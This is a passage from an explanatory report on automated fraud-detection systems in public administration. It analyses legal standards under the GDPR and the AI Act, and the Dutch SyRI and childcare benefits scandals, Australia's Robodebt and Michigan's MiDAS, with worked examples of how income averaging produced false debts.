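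The regulator also had to consider the returns that the tax authority's software does not select, which the authority processes without human involvement. Dutch law allows public bodies to take fully automated decisions, but not ones based on profiling. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens distinguishes two decisions: the choice not to select a return, which rests on profiling but has no significant effect, and the setting of the tax, which has a legal effect but does not rest on profiling. The regulator has the better argument on the amount of tax, which should be the same whatever the profile. A critic could still object that the computer sets the tax only because the profile was favourable, and that the SCHUFA judgment discourages splitting a process into steps that each escape the rule. The regulator's argument is less convincing for the people whom the software does select, because their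 treatment depends entirely on the profile.

The regulator did not investigate how the tax authority's tools work in practice. It acknowledged that "significantly" is a term of EU law, so it could offer only a general framework for interpreting the term.

### Does a caseworker's review change a system's legal status?

A provider cannot take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change, according to the European Commission. A provider can still mention a caseworker's role to help show that a task is merely preparatory. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

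Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits only fully automated decisions, so human review can take a decision outside the prohibition. Under the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's standard, the review must come after the software has made its selection and before the person feels any consequences. The official must also know how the selection rule, algorithm or technology works and understand how it influences the final decision. A caseworker who reads Leila's payslips carefully but doesn't know why the system flagged her would not meet that standard. The review would also be too late if the system had already stopped her payments.

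Under the social scoring ban, review matters only if it makes the score less important (section 2). If the worse treatment is the inspection itself, a fair review afterwards doesn't undo it.

An agency that calls its tool "advisory" may have a defence under data protection law but still be bound by the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The data protection defence depends on how caseworkers use the tool in practice.

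### Can a benefit fraud score be a prohibited crime prediction?

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Like the ban on social scoring, it has applied since February 2025. The exemption mentioned in section 2, for systems that support a human assessment, applies only if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

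Benefit fraud is a crime in many countries, so the ban could in principle cover a benefits agency. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices include a comparable example from taxation, which the Commission considers prohibited. A tax authority reviews everyone's returns with a tool that predicts criminal tax offences from traits such as dual nationality, place of birth and number of children, and uses the results to choose whom to investigate. People have already filed these returns, which suggests that the ban is not limited to predictions about the future.

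Most benefits models predict something different. Leila's score also picks up honest mistakes, which are not crimes. The argument for applying the ban would be stronger if the agency had trained its model only on proven fraud or sent high scores straight to criminal investigators.

Many countries also punish false claims with administrative penalties, and the Commission's guidelines place predictions of purely administrative offences outside the ban in Article 5(1)(d). However, an offence's classification in national law does not alone determine whether it is criminal. In the 2012 Bonda case, about a Polish farmer who had overstated the land for which he claimed EU aid, the Court of Justice also considered the nature of the offence and the nature and severity of the penalty. It concluded that cutting his aid was not a criminal penalty, although Polish prosecutors had charged him with subsidy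 fraud. By analogy, a model that predicts who will lose part of a benefit for a false declaration would probably fall outside the ban, while one that predicts who has committed the crime of fraud could fall within it.

The word "solely" narrows the ban further. If the agency had scored Leila only on her irregular hours and change of address, it would have relied on her profile alone. If the model also used the €300 difference between her declaration and the tax records, the agency could point to a verifiable fact. But that fact was weak evidence of a crime, since the money was arrears that did not count as income. The exemption requires the agency to have facts directly linked to criminal activity before the software assesses her, and a mismatch with an innocent explanation may not be enough.

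## How did Dutch agencies pick out suspected fraudsters?

The Dutch dispute over selection tools followed two cases in which the authorities scored people to find fraud. In the first, several agencies pooled their records in SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") until a court stopped them in 2020. In the second, the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, during years when the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. The authority ruined many of the families without using the model, though many people blame the model for the affair.

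### Whose records went into SyRI

SyRI grew out of joint inspections. In 2003 the agencies responsible for taxes, benefits and illegal work agreed to set up intervention teams, which investigated addresses in particular neighbourhoods. Two years later a project called Waterproof used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. The data protection regulator criticised the project, and investigators then linked records in a separate environment known as the black box, which they used until 2010. The Hague District Court (2020) set out this history in its judgment on SyRI.

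Parliament gave the method a legal basis from January 2014. Municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and the two national benefits agencies (UWV and SVB) could form a partnership and ask the social affairs minister to run their records through SyRI. The police and public prosecutors could ask for the results but could not supply data or start a project.

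The law listed 17 categories of data: work, fines and other sanctions, taxes, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, trade, housing, identity, civic integration, compliance history, education, pensions, reintegration into work, debts, benefits and subsidies, permits, and health insurance. Some were narrow, such as health insurance, which covered only whether a person was insured. The civic integration category covered whether the state had ordered someone to take an integration course. Such orders mostly go to immigrants, so the category could serve as a proxy for ethnic origin, a protected trait. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out.

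### From linked records to a risk report

A partnership first had to state its goal, the data each agency would supply and the risk model it wanted to use. The inspectorate had validated only one model, for what it called the neighbourhood-oriented approach. The agencies then sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that exchanges data for municipalities. Its staff replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the files and ran them through the model.

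The model awarded points for each risk indicator and had a cut-off score. Less likely circumstances earned more points. The government's examples included someone who receives welfare as a single person but health care allowance as part of a married couple, and someone who has several lock-up garages and registers multiple vehicles in a short time. If the first of these earned six points, a mismatched address earned three, and the cut-off was eight, a person with both would become a potential hit, but a person with only one would not. The real values were secret. Rare circumstances do not necessarily suggest fraud, and the state never showed the court how it had verified that its indicators did.

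The Inlichtingenbureau decoded the potential hits and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who dropped the ones they could explain and wrote risk reports on the rest. The agencies could use a report for up to 20 months, and the ministry could keep it in a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the people concerned, who would find out only if an investigator contacted them or they asked to see the register.

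The government described SyRI as data matching with a simple decision tree. If so, it was more like the comparison that found Leila's extra €300 than the model that gave her a score of 0.31. The court could not check this because the state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. The court accepted ministers' assurances that SyRI did not use deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

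### What SyRI found

Between 2008 and 2014 the intervention teams carried out 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its precursors. After the new law, the ministry approved only five SyRI projects: two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". People there could be examined without having claimed anything. In *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018), the city of Rotterdam announced that it would enter data on all households in two districts.

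The Capelle project covered five poor neighbourhoods. Its planners were concerned about single-parent families, migrant workers, rent arrears and the number of welfare claims, according to *Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel*, a report by VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. SyRI was late because the Inlichtingenbureau could not process data for Capelle and Eindhoven at the same time. So in April 2016 the team started with addresses its members already found suspicious, based on their own records and "professional intuition". It examined 113 addresses this way.

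SyRI later produced 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to 41 addresses, according to written answers that Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, gave to the MP Kathalijne Buitenweg (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018). Van Ark also explained that staff had selected another 113 files without SyRI. Investigators found no violation in 62 of them, so the staff's hit rate was 45% at best. Some press coverage, such as Privacy-Web's *SyRI algoritme dat burgers aanmerkt als hoog frauderisico*, had wrongly reported these results as 62 false positives among 113 high-risk reports from SyRI.

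SyRI's own hit rate in Capelle is unknown because, as far as Van Ark could establish, nobody investigated any of its reports. She first explained that some data fields had been filled in wrongly, so the team could not make full use of the links (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019). A draft of the project report gave a different reason, that most of the information was already known or out of date. She later admitted that the ministry had published this draft by mistake and that she could not trace why the final version differed (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020). Both explanations may be true. The ministry had already destroyed the project data, as the law required, so nobody could reconstruct what had happened. But the Inlichtingenbureau had kept the source files from Capelle and Eindhoven almost 18 months too long.

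SyRI had not detected a single case of fraud, according to research by the newspaper de Volkskrant cited by Privacy-Web. Rotterdam's mayor ended an experiment with the system in the summer of 2019, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). Computable's *Anti-fraudesysteem Syri schendt privacy* (2020) also reported problems with the technology or its implementation.

### What the Hague court decided, and what it left open

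Human rights lawyers, privacy groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the state, arguing mainly that SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and balances that aim fairly against the intrusion.

On 5 February 2020 the court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud, and that fraud was serious enough to justify a measure like SyRI. The claimants had not disputed the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The court also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

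The court found the law's safeguards inadequate. Because the model and its indicators were secret, nobody outside the government could check whether a risk report was justified, and the person it concerned could hardly contest it. Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The court did not object in principle to using SyRI only in poor districts, but it saw a risk that the system would make links based on low income or an immigration background. Analysts checked for errors, but this did not solve the problem because their method was also secret.

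The court also objected to the amount of data. Each agency judged for itself whether its files were necessary, and no independent body assessed the combined set before a project began. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The state did one privacy assessment when it drafted the law and none for the individual projects.

The court therefore declared the SyRI provisions non-binding, but it left several questions open:

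- It did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated against anyone, only that nobody could verify whether it did.
- It did not rule on whether a risk report was a prohibited automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.
- It did not decide whether the law was clear enough for people to foresee how the state would use their data.
- It left in force the general provision that lets agencies share data to fight fraud, and it did not condemn risk profiles as such.
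- It refused to order the state to publish its models or to destroy all the data it had collected.

The SyRI judgment bears on section 3's question of when a flag affects someone significantly. The court held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life even if no investigation followed, because the report could stay on file for two years, circulate among agencies and reach the police. The regulator's later view that a light, routine check normally has no such effect is compatible with that ruling. The judgment would help Leila less if her agency deleted her score after reading her payslips than if it shared the score with the tax office.

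In April 2020 Van Ark told the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, that the government would not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved effective. She also said that other risk-based checks and the intervention teams should continue, and that she wanted to develop a new instrument. The judgment did not affect other scoring models, such as those for student grants and for welfare in Rotterdam. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* concluded that the judgment's immediate effects were limited.

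### How the tax authority scored childcare claims

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare. Low-income families can receive up to 96% of the cost and high earners about a third. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so even careful parents may have to return some of the money. These details, and most of what follows about the authority's model, come from Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the data protection regulator's investigation and on parliamentary documents.

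In 2013 the authority introduced a model it called the risk classification model. Its developers built it from past applications, much like the model in Leila's case, and gave it several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied to a new application added points according to its weight. The model was also self-learning, so it could change how it scored people in response to new cases without a programmer writing the change.

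The authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. The official received no information about why an application had scored highly, so an official who found a missing document could not tell whether it had anything to do with the score.

One risk factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that this was not using nationality as a risk factor. That defence is weak, because asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen divides people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. The authority did have a reason to check foreign applicants' residence status, since only legal residents are entitled to the benefit. But the need for that check, which is part of assessing eligibility, doesn't make a legal resident with a foreign passport more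 likely to get the form wrong.

Press reports sometimes confuse this factor with the authority's records of dual nationality. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the authority still had such records for 1.4 million people in 2018 and used them to estimate the risk of fraud. But the factor Amnesty International describes recorded only whether someone was Dutch, so a parent with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality would presumably have counted as Dutch. The regulator could not rule out that officials used dual nationality in their manual searches.

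### How a flag became a debt

When the model selected a family, the authority immediately stopped the family's payments, before anyone had confirmed an error. Officials then asked the parents for more evidence that they qualified for the benefit. Parents who asked which document was missing or what detail was wrong often got no answer. After the review, an official could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small.

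If a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if a parent had paid her own share of the costs late or incompletely, the authority could reclaim the entire benefit. For example, a hypothetical parent with a low income and childcare costs of €12,000 a year would receive 96% of this, or €11,520, and have to pay the remaining €480 herself. If she paid only €400, the childcare provider would receive €11,920 in total. Adjusting her benefit to that amount would leave her owing about €77, but under the all-or-nothing rule she would owe the full €11,520. A high earner with the same costs who made the same mistake would owe about €4,000, because her benefit was smaller.

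People who owe the Dutch tax authority money can normally ask to repay it in instalments, but the authority refused this to parents it considered guilty of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Officials applied that label by default, without investigating, to people already marked as fraudsters if they had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. According to Amnesty International, the only purpose of the €3,000 threshold was to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. The invented parent above would have exceeded both limits and had to pay €11,520 at once.

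Families fell into debt. Some people lost their jobs or homes, and others suffered mental illness or divorce. The authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a financial reason to continue. In 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

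### How much of the harm came from the model?

The authority's officials also chose whole groups to investigate without using a model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. The alert concerned at most 2.5% of them. A special team, CAF, targeted childcare agencies it suspected of fraud and treated their clients as suspects. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one such case.

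The tax authority also kept a blacklist, called FSV, on which it registered at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses between 2013 and 2020. Officials consulted it when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications, and when they built risk models.

In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published an analysis of all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. On average, parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for some form of supervision, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). The gap was wider for some specific measures. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives these odds ratios for people of foreign descent:

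| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| CAF group investigations | 16.10 | no figure |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| FSV blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of selection in two groups, so it does not show directly how many times more likely selection was. If the model had selected 1 in 100 parents of Dutch descent, a ratio of 8.39 would mean that it selected about 8 in 100 parents of foreign descent. If it had selected 10 in 100 parents of Dutch descent, the ratio would mean 48 in 100 parents of foreign descent, which is less than five times as many. The ratios still allow a rough comparison of the two selection methods. In 2014 the disparity was greater in the manual group investigations than in the model, so replacing the model with officials would not have removed the discrimination.

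These ratios show whom the authority selected, but not how many families each method harmed. The compensation scheme does not give that number either, because parents qualify for it on grounds such as biased treatment, harsh application of the rules or an unjustified intent label, whether or not the model had selected the family. The share of families harmed through the model is therefore not known.

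The benefit began in 2005 and the model in 2013, so the model cannot have selected anyone in the first eight years. Amnesty International, which studied the model, calls it a small but important part of the affair. Even when the model did select a family, its flag led to the investigation and the stopped payments, but most of the debt came from the repayment rule.

### Fines, inquiries and compensation

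In November 2021 the data protection regulator fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for keeping records of Dutch parents' dual nationality, using nationality in the risk model and using it to search for organised fraud (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The tax authority should have deleted the dual nationality records by January 2014, according to Computable. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the regulator had raised two of the three fines to a higher category because the processing was discriminatory. The government called the findings very serious and apologised.

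In 2022 the regulator fined the authority €3.7 million for the blacklist. This included €1 million for processing the data without a legal basis and €750,000 for not properly specifying the purpose, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. The regulator blamed years of carelessness, negligence and discriminatory methods, and also criticised the ministry's leadership and the minister. Such fines go to the treasury, so the money in effect stayed with the state.

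A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry looked at fraud policy across social security as well as childcare benefit. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), held the government, parliament and the courts jointly responsible for violating people's basic rights and warned that it could happen again. Parliament had passed the laws and demanded a tougher approach to fraud, and judges had upheld the repayments.

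The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received the money, at a cost of at least €570 million. The figure of 26,000 victims in section 1 is an early estimate. By 2025 more than 68,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised over 40,000 as victims. Parents who lost more than €30,000 can claim more, but this requires further assessments, and many were still waiting for a final settlement in 2025. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no specific redress for discrimination by the model.

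In August 2025 the regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, when the regulator sent the ministry a reassessment of how the tax authority organises privacy protection, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline listed under NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

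## How did Robodebt and Michigan's system turn averaged income into debts?

In the Dutch affair, the tax authority often turned a small mistake into a large debt, whereas agencies in Australia and Michigan claimed money from many people who had made no mistake. The Australian and Michigan systems averaged people's income and treated the average as what they had earned while on benefits.

### A false debt from true figures

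Owen, another invented claimant, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, or $26,000 in total. He then loses his job, claims unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly reports earning nothing in them. His employer correctly tells the tax office that it paid him $26,000 that year.

Averaging spreads the $26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150 a fortnight (these rates are invented). Owen's assumed income is $850 above that threshold, so the software calculates that the agency overpaid him by $425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $5,525.

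The same calculation would be right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefits. That person would have the same annual total as Owen but different employment dates. If Owen's employer had reported his dates, the software would have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights he worked and found no debt. Australian employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year.

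Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the official inquiry into Robodebt, found that almost no benefit recipients had stable incomes, according to ANU Reporter. He also wrote on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that averaging serves students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

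### What Australian staff used to check

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, had matched recipients' declared income against tax records for years before Robodebt. Staff chose about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, asked the recipient about the difference and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

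Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later identified five changes from the old procedure. Most of this account of how the scheme worked comes from the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

| | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax data | Prompted a review | Enough to support a debt without confirmation |
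| Burden of proof | Officers gathered the evidence | Recipients had to disprove the figure |
| Averaging | Limited use, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless the recipient supplied acceptable evidence |
| Staff | Handled each review | Left out of most cases, as far as possible |
| Period | Reviews year by year | Several years at once, going back about five |

The department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and the government later added five more years. Officials appear to have assumed that each discrepancy was probably a debt. But a discrepancy can be innocent, as Leila's was, and staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money.

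Once the online system was running, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, about as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

### How silence or a correct answer produced a debt

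The department wrote to recipients about the difference between the two sets of records and told them to explain it online. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. Some recipients had moved from the address on file or had stopped checking an online account they last used years before. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to produce most of the debts.

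People who did reply could also get a false debt. The website showed them their employer's name and their earnings for the year, and asked whether these were correct. Owen would have confirmed the $26,000, because it was true. The system would then have averaged it without warning him that it would. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online scheme.

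To avoid this, Owen would have needed payslips up to five years old. When the scheme started, the department's website advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some former employees did not want to reveal they had been on benefits.

The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would have raised Owen's debt to $6,077.50. Under social security law, such a penalty required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the legal grounds for the fee. If people did not pay, the department could deduct money from their current benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors. Some people first learned of the debt from the collectors.

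The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when the employer's name did not match. Fixing these faults would not have helped Owen, whose debt came from the method itself.

### The legal warnings

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might not comply with the law. Ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes.

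By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal that did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved it without new legislation. According to passages quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Royal Commission concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed.

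After news reports of wrong debts and a young man's suicide spread in December 2016 and January 2017, the Department of Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers. The lawyer thought averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" when a recipient had not supplied information, but cited no legislation or case law. A missing reply is not evidence that someone earned money in a particular fortnight. An agency does need a way to act when people ignore its questions, but the department had legal powers to ask employers, and its staff had used them before 2015.

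The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Only the arithmetic was accurate, as it is for Owen's $5,525. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging, but officials never had the advice finalised or acted on it.

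Two legal challenges in 2019 ended the practice. After Madeleine Masterton brought the first, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income over exactly the same period. The government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish her debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

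### How much Robodebt cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The average claim was about A$4,100 per person. Section 1 incorrectly described the 433,000 as notices rather than people.

Some of the people who received letters did owe money. The class action covered about 648,000 people, and around 202,000 of them either owed at least as much as they had paid or had debts that officials had calculated from payslips and similar evidence.

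Published totals for the settlement range from A$112 million to A$2.4 billion because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| A$112 million | Compensation under the 2021 settlement, including legal costs |
| A$751 million | Money the government had recovered and agreed to refund |
| A$1.2 billion | The government's total in November 2020: A$112 million in compensation, A$721 million in refunds and A$398 million in dropped debts |
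| A$1.763 billion | All the averaged debts it withdrew, including the A$751 million people had paid |
| A$475 million | Compensation under the 2026 settlement |
| A$548.5 million | The same A$475 million, plus up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration |
| A$2.4 billion | A press total for the cost to the government |

*Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* gives the A$1.2 billion figure, and ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* lists its parts. The larger A$1.763 billion figure already includes the refunds. Doraisamy's *Robodebt class action settlement approved* (2021) breaks it down into A$751 million that people had paid, A$744 million still outstanding on partly paid debts, and A$268 million on debts nobody had begun to pay. The Royal Commission gives slightly lower figures of A$746 million refunded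 and A$1.751 billion written off.

The A$2.4 billion figure comes from The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) and roughly equals the withdrawn debts plus both settlements. But about A$1 billion of it is money the government never collected and had no right to. The government has refunded about A$751 million and agreed to pay up to A$660 million in the two settlements, not counting the cost of running and correcting the scheme.

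### Compensation and misconduct

The 2021 Robodebt settlement paid nothing to people who had not handed over any money. It covered about 394,000 people, who would have received around A$260 each on average after approved legal costs. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

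The Royal Commission, set up in August 2022 and led by Catherine Holmes, published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Its July 2023 report described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. Two former recipients then sought to reopen the settlement, alleging that public officers had known of the illegality or been recklessly indifferent to it. The government agreed to a new settlement before a court decided that claim.

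Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. People who paid money towards an invalid debt can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who really owed at least what they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that they suffered a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives and partners can also claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt materially contributed to someone's death.

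About 125,000 people have registered for compensation, according to The New Daily, fewer than a third of the 433,000. One person who objected to the settlement pointed out that many victims were vulnerable people who were unlikely to realise they had to register this time. Any of the A$475 million left at the end goes back to the government. The Federal Court of Australia expects the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

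The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate. The anti-corruption body's inspector criticised how its commissioner had acted after declaring a conflict of interest, and an investigation began in April 2025. It ended in March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against two former senior officials. The anti-corruption body's *Operation Myrtleford* concluded that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled social services officials while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

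The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identified him as one of the six. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because criminal courts could not use key admissions from its investigation, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

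### How Michigan turned a discrepancy into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The state wanted to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the Ford School (2024), the University of Michigan's public policy school. Agency staff and private contractors had designed the software to automate as many decisions about a claim as possible.

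MiDAS searched the agency's records for discrepancies and flagged the claimants involved. It sent them multiple-choice questionnaires, ran their answers through logic trees (fixed sequences of yes-or-no rules) and issued a decision. If the decision was that a claimant had committed fraud, MiDAS also started collecting the money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described this process in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst. Inc*.

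The questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected the claimant. If nobody returned it, the software made a finding of fraud. Some answers also led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's summary of the appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). According to Midpage's summary of an earlier ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), any affirmative answer was enough. On either account, claimants could not know which answer would be treated as an admission. The agency also ran old claims through MiDAS, some from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology, so claimants could face questions about jobs they had left years earlier.

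Averaging created many of the discrepancies. The agency spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly across its 13 weeks. Suppose Owen had worked in Michigan, earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits for the remaining eight. Averaging would have assigned him wages of $500 a week for the whole quarter. He had reported no wages for the last eight weeks, so the agency would have concluded that he had worked in secret.

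In Australia this mistake led to a debt and a 10% fee, but in Michigan it led to a finding of fraud. That finding ended the claimant's benefits immediately and carried a penalty of four times the overpayment. With a hypothetical benefit of $300 a week, Owen would have owed $2,400 for the eight weeks plus $9,600 in penalties. The agency could take the $12,000 from his wages and tax refunds.

Many people could not appeal in time. The state auditor found that the agency failed to give proper notice in 2014 to those it accused, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The questionnaires and fraud decisions carried the agency director's name under the words "authorized by", although in thousands of cases no official had looked at the claim.

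### Were decisions better when staff took part?

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. It then reviewed the findings from the previous two years, starting with those the software had made without staff. Michigan Building Trades gives detailed counts from the review, and the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for cases in which staff had some part.

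| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 of about 28,000 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

Decisions involving staff had far fewer errors, but almost half were still wrong or unproven. Cases with and without staff involvement may also have differed in kind, so the gap does not show exactly how much staff improved the decisions.

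The reasons for reversal suggest why staff did not do better. In 72% of the reversed cases with staff involvement, the original finding came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. These were about 4,950 cases, or a third of all the reviewed cases with staff involvement. Without these reversals, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. A caseworker who accepted the averaged figure would have repeated the software's mistake even if she read the rest of the file carefully.

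The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers did not cooperate. Some people may therefore have had their findings reversed even though they hid earnings. The reversals were still right, because a state that accuses someone of fraud has to prove it.

The 93% figure is often quoted as MiDAS's overall error rate, but it covers only the cases the computer decided alone. If the agency had reversed the remaining staff cases at the same rate as those it had reviewed by May 2017, about two-thirds of all the findings would have been wrong or unproven. The state auditor's 92% error rate comes from the small group of people who appealed, who may have had stronger cases than those who didn't.

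The Ford School also reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The agency says that figure includes everyone whose case was under review, even those whose fraud findings it confirmed. The number wrongly accused must therefore be lower, although the agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations just in the cases decided without staff.

Of the 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement, only 13% led to a refund, for a total of $722,093. In many cases the agency had not yet collected anything.

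### The Michigan lawsuits

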